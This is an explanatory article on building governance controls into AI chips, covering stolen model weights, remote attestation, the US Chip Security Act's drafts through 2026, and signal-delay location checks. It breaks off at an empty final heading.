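# Controls built into AI chips, and whether they could govern inference as well as training

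## Why a stolen model escapes rules about training, and what a chip could do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) designed by the American company NVIDIA. Over the past few years, researchers and some legislators have proposed building controls into these chips, such as location checks, permits that expire, meters that count the chip's work, and encryption that ties a model to approved machines. The proposals mostly target chips smuggled past export rules and the training of very large models. Theft of a finished model is a different problem, because the thief does not need to train it.

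### Weights, training and inference

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a usable copy of them can run the model. Training determines the weights. The developer feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. For a frontier model (one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do), this takes a very large number of chips and often months. Inference is the use of the finished model. A chip holds the weights in memory and, without changing them, combines them with a user's input to produce the output one token, or word fragment, at a time.

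For example, Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs). At one byte per weight, the file is about 405 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and in the combined memory of one server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so the model would have to generate some 47 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training did.

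A model's weights can also be stolen from more places during inference than during training. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a design for hiding weights in a chip's memory, training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while inference spreads the same unchanging weights over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites.

### One theft

An intruder who copied the weights of a model about that size from a company's servers could run it on eight second-hand H100s. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their closed models, but a bigger one would need a few more servers.

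The main AI laws don't cover running a stolen model. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶, as did the reporting rule in US Executive Order 14110 until the order was revoked in January 2025. All three thresholds count training compute, and the rules apply to the developer. The company in the story crossed the threshold long ago and filed its paperwork. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU and US instruments and the UK's emerging code and found that none of them addresses inference. Even if a rule counted the intruder's operations toward the EU threshold, eight H100s running at their full rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second each would take about twenty years to reach it.

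Physical surveillance does no better. Rahman points out that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because grid monitors and satellites can detect its power draw and bulk. But the intruder's eight chips and their server draw about ten kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car delivers. The tightest registration rule that Rahman considers, from an international agreement proposed in 2025, would cover clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is twice what the intruder has.

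Some technical proposals would not stop the intruder because they are designed to allow inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see promise in capping the rate at which data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The cap would be high enough for text, so that inference can continue, but too low for the gradients (corrections to the weights) that chips exchange in training. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is designed to detect training disguised as inference, but the intruder really is running inference.

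This is the stolen-weights gap: rules that watch training runs do not notice somebody who stole a finished model and only runs it.

How much a theft matters depends on what the thief wants. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that stolen weights could become less valuable. If training compute levels off and models come to depend on heavy computation at the time of use, a thief avoids only the cost of training and must still cover the cost of running the model, which would be most of the total at the scale on which leading models now operate. The premise has partly held up, since estimates that Rahman lists put GPT-5's training compute at only about three times GPT-4's. But the argument applies much better to a thief who wants to open a rival service than to one who wants to run a few copies for a month to break into networks. Besides the results of the developer's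 spending on compute, the weights also contain its know-how, which a thief could not simply buy.

Either way, the thief needs chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that overseeing inference requires knowing about every running copy of a model. They favour keeping the weights inside a few guarded data centres, and warn that this "may be the only chance to monitor inference". Once the weights are stolen, the remaining option is to control chips. They think restricting nearly all the world's AI chips might work, with great difficulty, if the model needs more than about 64 leading chips, but probably wouldn't if it runs on consumer hardware.

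### Putting the rule in the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its enclosure or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip) that reports on or limits how the chip is used. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also include network cards and switches. They note that a mechanism does not always require a new chip, since a firmware update that uses existing features may be enough.

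The first proposals focused on training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed firmware that would periodically save snapshots of a model's weights, so that inspectors could later check what a chip had trained (described in Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Two reports from 2024 made the idea more general. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlined a hardened security module for every high-end data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where required, it held a current operating licence. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that the engineering would take 18 months to four years. They named export enforcement as an especially promising early use and included credible reports of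 large training runs among the later uses.

The other report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, was on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. It described chips that could link at high speed only to a fixed set of other chips, and an "offline licensing" scheme in which, according to Ansari's summary, a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

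People tend to think of spyware when they hear about such controls, and there is a precedent. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice messages. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption. CNAS anticipated the concern about spying and said its scheme needs no secret monitoring, because the owner makes a claim and the chip supplies evidence that it is true.

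### How a chip proves something to a stranger

That evidence relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce signatures and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. Chip makers sign their firmware this way, and the chip rejects firmware that fails the check. Without this check, the chip's owner could evade any rule in the firmware by loading a version that left it out.

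The checking has to start in a part of the chip that the owner cannot alter. This part, called the root of trust, holds a secret key and checks the firmware. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 at manufacture and issues a signed statement, called a certificate, for the matching public key. As the chip boots, it also computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the code.

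Remote attestation puts these pieces together, so that a chip can prove its identity and software state to a distant verifier. A user of NVIDIA's developer forum set out the sequence for the H100's generation in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it as a challenge.
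2. The chip returns a report with its firmware fingerprints and the nonce, signed with its private key.
3. The verifier obtains the chip's certificate and follows the chain of signatures up to NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the possible verdicts on a certificate as valid, expired, invalid or revoked.
4. Using the public key in that certificate, the verifier checks the signature on the report. The nonce shows that the report is new and that nobody recorded it last month.
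5. The verifier compares the fingerprints with reference values for known firmware.

A chip that passes the check is, in NVIDIA's terms, genuine hardware running authentic NVIDIA firmware. The check doesn't establish who owns the chip, where it is or whose weights are in its memory, and a stolen model will run normally on a chip that passes.

The H100's attestation was also designed for a different purpose. NVIDIA built it for confidential computing, which means running code on data that stays encrypted outside a protected area of the processor. A cloud customer uses it to keep secrets from the company that owns the machine. According to NVIDIA, the protections turn on when the chip boots in a particular mode, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) adds that they also require a CPU with its own protections. Whoever runs the server chooses the boot mode and the CPU. In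 chip governance, that person may be the adversary, with physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. CNAS concedes that makers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The private key especially needs protection because someone who extracts it can send false answers in the chip's name, as Scher and Thiergart warn about location checks.

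### What the proposals ask a chip to establish

Some proposals, including the Chip Security Act introduced in the US Congress in 2025, concern checking where a chip is. Usually, a trusted server at a known place times the chip's signed replies. This check works the same whether the chip is training or running a model. It reveals nothing about the model itself, so someone using a stolen model will pass if their chips are at the location given in their export papers.

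Other controls determine whether the chip may run at all. An offline licence is a signed permission, checked by the chip itself, to work for a set time or amount of computation. James Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which separately checks for current authorisation. A regulator could stop a thief from running a stolen model by withholding authorisation, provided it knew which chips the thief was using.

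Usage metering counts how much computation a chip has done. Eight chips that generate text all day produce an ordinary count, but the count becomes useful when the owner has also declared what the chips were for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, proposes comparing the total work done with the declared work and looking for unexplained chip-hours. This comparison could expose an insider who ran a stolen model on an employer's registered chips, but it would miss the intruder in the back room, who declares nothing.

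Workload verification, which establishes what a chip is running, comes closest to addressing the theft itself. It ranges from telling training apart from inference to identifying a particular model, and only identifying the model would separate a stolen copy from a licensed one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor on the device that would make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. No such processor is ready, and Ansari's hardware survey rates the design as still needing research and development. Another approach is to encrypt the model's weights, so that a chip must prove it is approved before it gets the key.

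O'Gara and colleagues also list checks on how many chips are wired together. Such limits are meant to hinder big training clusters and leave smaller-scale inference alone, so they are unsuited to controlling the use of a stolen model.

### Four questions

How much any of these mechanisms could do about a stolen model depends on whether it acts on inference, which chips carry it, whether it needs their owner's cooperation, and whether it prevents the model's use or only reveals it.

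The attestation NVIDIA sells today applies to inference as much as to training. The H100 and later data-centre chips support it, but the A100, from the previous generation, lacks the confidential-computing features. Attestation depends on the owner's cooperation, because somebody has to connect the server and pass the challenge along. It also prevents nothing by itself, so the intruder can leave the network cable unplugged and keep running the model.

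A licence gives the owner a reason to cooperate. If it expires unless the owner renews it, and renewal requires a successful attestation, the chip stops working when the owner stays silent. CNAS proposed licences for this purpose, to deal with users who refuse a legally required check. The owner's remaining option is to attack the hardware, and a thief is better placed to do that than an ordinary company. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident seals could be secure enough where inspectors visit from time to time, but inspectors can't check a thief's chips if the thief has hidden them.

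Whether a chip carries a mechanism depends mostly on when it was made. Ansari's hardware survey cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Until then, a thief can run a stolen model on chips without it.

Revealing a theft helps only if someone can act on it in time. A signal that a chip is in the wrong country may prompt an investigation, and a company that learns its model has been stolen can at least warn the people the model might be used against. But by then the thief has already been able to use the model and may have copied it to another machine.

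## The Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

The Chip Security Act would make one of these mechanisms, the location check, a condition of exporting AI chips from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. A week later, Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with six colleagues from both parties. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill.

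The Chip Security Act is about chip smuggling. Its first version also created two ways to introduce controls that would affect someone who stole an AI model, but its drafters removed both within four months.

### The text of May 2025

Under the Senate text, the Secretary of Commerce would have had 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The required "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, as long as it established the chip's location with techniques feasible on the day of enactment.

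Export licence holders would also have had to report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. The reports would have gone to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

A second stage went well beyond location. Within a year, Commerce had to assess further mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use of the chips. The assessment had to cover "workload verification methods", as well as "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that somebody had acquired illicitly, which could mean a smuggled chip that slows down or stops. If the Secretary found any mechanism appropriate, exporters would have had to build it in within two years of the assessment, so about three years after enactment at the latest. For each method Commerce also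 had to estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat it at scale. (That requirement is still in the 2026 text.)

The House version, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, is nearly identical. The main difference is that the Senate version would involve the Secretary of Defense in the assessments.

Neither version mentions model weights. The "theft" in the preamble is theft of circuits and computing hardware, and the "unauthorized use" that Commerce had to study is unauthorised use of a chip. That arguably doesn't cover someone who runs stolen weights on a chip they own, in a country where they are allowed to have it.

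### What the drafters changed

Most of the changes to the *Chip Security Act* came early. The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft doubled the first deadline to a year and added examples of qualifying mechanisms. It also shifted the later assessment's focus from unauthorised use of chips to diversion, meaning their movement to an unauthorised place or user.

At the end of August, Huizenga recast the bill as an amendment to that year's defence bill, without either study. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), is visibly unfinished. The report to Congress is due a year before the deadline for the assessment it is supposed to cover, and a drafter has left a question in brackets about what record the law would require.

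The most recent full text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the next defence bill in late June 2026.

| | May 2025 (Senate) | August 2025 (House draft) | June 2026 (House amendment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
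| Methods named | None | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | Audits, company attestations, pings, others |
| Study of workload verification | Yes | No | No |
| Study of altering illicitly acquired chips | Yes | No | No |
| Further mechanisms, if Commerce favours them | Secretary must require them | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice to Congress | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
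| Duty to require kill switches or geofencing | Not addressed | None | None |
| Duty to cover chips in the United States | Not addressed | Not addressed | None |

The change in the second row may be the most important. The 2025 version required the mechanism to establish where a chip was, while the June amendment requires it to establish only that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary names. If a chip moved from its licensed site in Malaysia to a warehouse in Thailand, it would no longer be at its documented location, but it would not have reached a destination of concern unless the Secretary had named Thailand.

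The methods are looser too. An exporter could satisfy the June text in any of these ways, if Commerce agrees:

- Auditors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable periodically attests that all its chips are accounted for. The Secretary must first determine that the company keeps continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.
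- A trusted "landmark server" pings the chip and times the reply. How accurately this can place a chip is a technical question of its own.
- Some other mechanism demonstrates "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only the ping depends on the chip. A large American cloud company could comply for its foreign data centres without adding any new function to its chips. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

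The strength of the duty has also changed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a 2026 essay by Laiba Rehman, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which requires chips to carry a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version replaced that phrase with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself will have sent to Congress. It also made the reporting duty optional for Commerce, whose final rule "may" require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. It dropped the earlier duty to report a chip that had gone to the wrong user in any country.

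Under its closing provisions, the June amendment does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a set area.) It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the section's rules to chips in the United States.

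This list limits only what Congress is ordering and is not a ban. It preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law, though whether those powers would cover a kill switch is a separate legal question. The lost studies are also still allowed. Commerce must still examine "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use of the chips, so the Secretary could choose to study workload verification. That study probably won't happen, though, because it isn't required and the industry dislikes the subject.

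### Which chips, and when

The June amendment covers chips and computers under certain codes in the Commerce Department's export list, chiefly 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, along with anything functionally equivalent. It excludes central processing units, chips that mainly route network traffic, and products that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. It therefore covers the H100s in the intruder's server but not a gaming card that can run a smaller model.

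If President Trump signed the June text on the last day of 2026, Commerce's first report to Congress would be due by late July 2027 and its proposed regulations by late September. The final rule and the requirement itself would be due by the end of 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to complete its first assessment of stronger mechanisms, and another two years to require them. The deadline for requiring them would therefore fall in late 2030, compared with about the end of 2029 under the May 2025 schedule.

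Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, considers these periods far too long and points out that they are maximums, so Commerce could move faster. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", arguing that audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because otherwise people can clear a site before the inspectors come. The analogy doesn't quite fit, because nuclear inspectors look for hidden material, while chip auditors check that no chips are missing. To pass the count, a smuggler would have to bring the chips back, borrow others or put dummies in the racks. A month's warning makes all of that easier, so the recommendation still holds. If the auditor also made each chip sign a challenge with its own key, the audit would catch the dummies and the borrowed chips.

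Chips already abroad are a bigger gap. The requirement applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so on the most natural reading it does not cover a chip that left the United States before the rule and has stayed with the same owner. Reselling the chip would trigger the requirement, because US export law counts a change of end user within one country as a transfer. The reseller would then have to arrange a mechanism, but a smuggler would not comply. Commerce may, but does not have to, verify the ownership and location of chips that exporters have already shipped, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. For older chips, the record's usefulness would depend on how much effort Commerce put into tracing them.

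The Secretary could waive any requirement. In the August 2025 draft, the Secretary first had to try a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The June amendment instead requires the Secretary, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that the government's other export powers have failed to deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

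This is harder to use than the earlier waiver, but it has no expiry date and would become available when untracked foreign chips are plentiful. A thief could then buy untracked chips from foreign makers, and American makers could stop tracking theirs too.

### From the committee to the defence bill

On March 25, 2026, the day before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill, the campaign group FDD Action urged members to support it as a bipartisan way to detect and prevent smuggling (*Action Alert*, 2026). The committee approved it 42 to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Its chairman, Brian Mast, said the aim was to be confident that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

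The unanimous committee vote did not guarantee the bill a floor vote, so the sponsors turned again to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July, according to a news item on a senator's website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026), the Senate's package of agreed changes to the defence bill was to include the Chip Security Act and two companions: the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips. The administration had not yet taken a public position on any of them. Beijing denounced the measures within days, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

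In August, three conservative groups wrote to the House leadership to demand that the bills stay in the final text. One of them, American Compass, described the Chip Security Act as requiring location verification technology, but an exporter could satisfy the act's text with an audit. Semafor, which first reported the letter, said the bills faced opposition from the White House, although Huizenga had argued in March that the act directly supports the administration's AI Action Plan.

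Cotton's bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee in May 2025. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the final approval needed and that leaders expected to release the package within days.

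On December 4 there was agreement to include the bill but no final public text, so the details above could still change. Faisal describes the agreed measure as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which sounds like the June approach. Both chambers must then pass the package, and President Trump must sign it. The latest indication of his view is the White House opposition that Semafor reported in August, but he would have to veto the whole defence bill to block a few chip provisions.

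### Objections to the mandate

The semiconductor industry's main objection is commercial. Some industry groups worried that the mandate would hamper American sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news story. The worry is reasonable, because a foreign bank or ministry may not want a processor that reports to a server on Washington's behalf, particularly if a competitor sells one that does not.

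The same story reports a letter from other companies that support the bill and vehemently dispute that it would hurt sales. Supporters think the bill could increase sales, because the government could allow exports to countries such as Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear that the chips would move on to China. From the start, the bill has directed Commerce to tell Congress whether chips with the mechanisms could go to more countries on easier terms. But Commerce would only have to make recommendations, so the industry would bear the costs without any guarantee of looser export rules.

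In November, Newsroom America relayed a report by MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, while the industry was opposing the bill. This is an account of a private conversation, and Foster co-sponsors the bill. It also doesn't answer the commercial objection, since a company can think a rule is feasible and still expect to lose customers over it. Better evidence of feasibility came on November 30, when, as Faisal reports, Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies abroad to run its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which can track chips for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking can't be done, at least where the chips' owner cooperates.

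The security objection is that a location check by ping adds code to the chip to receive and answer outside challenges, and any such code is a new point of attack. The same code would run on a very large number of machines, in hospitals and laboratories as well as data centres, so one flaw could expose all of them. An attacker who could forge the replies could also make smuggled chips look compliant.

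The drafters plainly knew of the problem. Since May 2025 the bill has required Commerce to analyse "the potential for the introduction of new vulnerabilities" into the chips. In the June amendment, however, this analysis is part of the assessment of later, stronger mechanisms. It may come two years after enactment, when the first mechanisms would already be in use. For those first mechanisms, Commerce has only a general instruction to follow best practice in security and privacy. The August 2025 draft also contained a disclaimer of any duty to require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, which the June text narrows to mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" it.

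How serious the risk is depends on what the new code can do. Recent data-centre chips already sign answers to challenges for attestation, and a ping can reuse that function. A flaw in code that can shut the chip down would be worse than a flaw in code that only answers challenges, because it would let an attacker turn off somebody else's data centre. The June text requires only code that answers challenges. If even that seems too risky, Commerce could accept an audit, which adds no code.

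The record of chips seems a more neglected danger. A record of where every exported AI chip is and who is using it would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and would show criminals where to find chips worth stealing or breaking into. The June amendment requires Commerce to prioritise confidentiality when it develops the later mechanisms, but sets no specific rules for protecting the record.

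### Applying the text to a thief

Return to the intruder who has copied a model's weights and needs eight H100s to run it.

Suppose a thief runs a stolen model on an eight-chip server lawfully placed in Frankfurt. None of the June mechanisms would detect the model. If a landmark server pings the chips, their responses show that they are in Frankfurt. If Commerce relies on audits instead, the auditor confirms that all eight chips are present. If the chips belong to an American cloud company where the thief works, the company can truthfully attest that all its chips are accounted for.

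A lawyer might argue that switching a chip to a stolen model is a change of end use, which export law also counts as a transfer. The Act would then require the chip to have a location mechanism, which it already has.

The May 2025 version would have done no better at first, but its study of workload verification might have led to a requirement after about three years. That depended on Commerce finding a method that worked, and the designs that could identify a particular model were still at the research stage. The redraft therefore removed a chance of later protection. The May text would also have helped in one narrower case, where the thief had bought the chips from the licensed user without authorisation. An exporter who learned of the sale would have had to report the change of user. Under the June text, such a sale within Germany isn't diversion to a destination of concern.

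Smuggling is the case where the Act could have an effect, provided that the chip left the United States after the rule took effect and has gone to a destination of concern. The company might notice because the chip answers a ping from too far away or stops answering, or because an auditor finds an empty slot in the rack. If the final rule includes the optional reporting duty, the company has a reasonable time to check for a fault and must then tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can investigate the buyer and refuse further licences.

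Meanwhile the chip keeps working, because the June text does not require a mechanism that would stop it. If audits happen once a year, a chip that disappears the day after one could go unnoticed for almost twelve months. Eight H100s running a model with 405 billion weights at a tenth of their rated speed would generate about five billion tokens in a month. The bureau eventually learns that some chips are missing, but not that they are running a stolen model, so it has no particular reason to treat these eight as more urgent than any others.

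The other study in the May 2025 text, on altering illicitly acquired chips, was the only part of any version that pointed toward stopping this thief. A chip that throttled itself after failing to prove its location would be useless for running a stolen model, even if nobody knew about the theft. But this mechanism would also be very close to the kill switch that later drafts deliberately did not require.

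The Act could still hinder the thief indirectly. If tracking deters smugglers, fewer chips would reach places where the thief can buy them without being questioned. This would hinder someone who wanted ten thousand chips for a rival service more than someone who wanted eight. The effect would be smaller as long as plenty of chips that predate the rule are available abroad.

**A rented chip in the United States.** The thief opens an account with an American cloud company under a false name, uploads the weights and pays by the hour. Every version of the bill attaches its requirements to exports and transfers abroad, and this chip stays in the United States. The June amendment adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply its rules to chips in the United States, which changes little here. If the thief is abroad, only the thief's instructions and the model's answers cross the border.

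The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the December package, comes closer. As Faisal describes it, the act also targets Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips remotely, but the provision covers data centres overseas and depends on who the customer is. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A tag on the rented chip would correctly identify that country as the United States.

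## Checking a chip's location by signal delay, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Delay-based location verification, the "ping" that the Chip Security Act would accept, works because no signal travels faster than light. If a server receives a chip's reply a thousandth of a second after sending a request, the chip must be fairly close, whatever its owner claims. Supporters prefer this method to satellite positioning because GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mentions a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals for about $200.

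### One check

Suppose a company in Tokyo has imported an H100, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. A check goes roughly like this:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip's network address and starts a clock.
2. The CPU in the chip's machine receives the number and passes it to the chip, because most GPUs can't run network protocols themselves.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key, as it does for attestation, and the CPU sends the signed reply back.
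4. The landmark server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
5. The landmark server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

As in attestation, the random number rules out a recorded reply and the signature rules out another computer's.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and back, so a reply that takes 1 millisecond can have come from at most 150 km away. In optical fibre, light travels at about two thirds of that speed, which brings the limit down to 100 km. In general:

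maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The Tokyo example comes from IAPS, which used real network measurements. A round trip between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka takes about 9.3 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, a circle that just misses the north-eastern corner of China. If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip rises to about 48.5 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km. A circle that large contains most of China but also Tokyo, so the regulator learns only that the chip could be in China.

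The radii of both circles are much larger than the true distances, about 400 km for Tokyo and 1,360 km for Shanghai. If the regulator used the speed of light in a vacuum, to guard against unusual radio or laser links, the reply from a chip that really is in Tokyo would allow a distance of up to 1,400 km, which would put Shanghai inside the circle. From some experiments with real ping times, IAPS guesses that this stricter rule might fail more than half the time to clear chips that are where they are reported to be. The simplest remedy is to put a landmark in Tokyo.

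### More servers, smaller areas

Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. Adding landmarks can only shrink the area where the circles overlap, but how much it shrinks depends on where the landmarks are.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented GPUs. In one run, on a machine in Sofia, 30 of 48 landmarks gave usable times and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The overlap of the circles excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For an Nvidia B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, and got replies from 169 devices. The nearest measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km. Together the devices placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre and excluded all eleven decoy locations. An older V100 was farther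 from the nearest reliable device, and its location could only be determined to within 270 km.

These numbers are encouraging, but Alpay and Alpay measured the delay to the network port of the machine that held the GPU, not the delay of a reply signed by the GPU. The numbers show how precise a check the network allows.

One of the 169 devices reported a physically impossible time because it had been registered at the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay easily discarded it because they had 168 others to compare it against. An adversary who took over a landmark could make it report false times, and IAPS cites work in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the apparent location by about 700 km. In *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), Peiyao Sheng and colleagues describe a protocol that still works when some landmarks report false times.

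### What the network adds

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. IAPS also reports that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averages about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. In 356 milliseconds, a signal in fibre could travel to a point 35,600 km away and back. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply slower than 200 milliseconds can't rule out any location.

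Each millisecond the chip spends producing the signature also adds 100 km to the radius, unless the verifier knows how long signing takes and subtracts that time.

An unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes several remedies. Each landmark would ping the chip about 20 times and keep only the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a message. The landmarks would also ping one another across known distances to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. A curve drawn from those measurements would give a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the known cases fall below it.

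This makes the circles much smaller, but they are no longer physical limits. On the same data, about one genuine measurement in twenty would put a chip outside its own circle. The document therefore recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that go further and use each landmark's past data to find the most likely location. These methods are more precise in ordinary conditions, but they depend on the network behaving as it has before, and a smuggler can change how it behaves.

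### Adding and removing delay

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is near, but an owner can easily slow a reply by holding it or sending it by a longer route, so a slow reply is no evidence that the chip is far away. Twenty extra milliseconds add 2,000 km to the radius within which the chip could be.

This asymmetry isn't a problem if the rule puts the burden of proof on the owner. IAPS suggests a hard limit: if no reply arrives within a set number of milliseconds, the regulator can't rule out that the chip is in a restricted country and should investigate. Under that rule, a smuggler gains nothing by adding delay. Added delay is more of a threat to systems that estimate the chip's position. IAPS cites a 2010 attack that moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection.

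GeoComply, which sells location checks, wrote *The Chip Security Act* (2026) with an advocacy group. The paper claims that it is physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is. IAPS disagrees, because an adversary could speed up the chip's replies by leasing "dark fibre", spare optical cable that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet.

No one can send a signal faster than light, but many people can get a connection faster than the ordinary internet. For the chip in Shanghai, a perfectly straight fibre to Osaka would cut the round trip from 48.5 milliseconds to about 13.6. The chip would still fail if the regulator required a reply within 10 milliseconds, but it would pass if the regulator allowed 20 to accommodate honest owners on slow connections. GeoComply's claim therefore holds for a limit based on the speed of light but not for one that allows for normal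 traffic.

Nearby places are harder to tell apart by signal delay. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, or 1 millisecond there and back by fibre. IAPS roughly estimates that a leased line between them would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which someone with a few thousand smuggled chips could afford. The regulator would need a landmark in Gdansk and a delay limit below 1 millisecond to tell the two cities apart.

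### If someone copies the key

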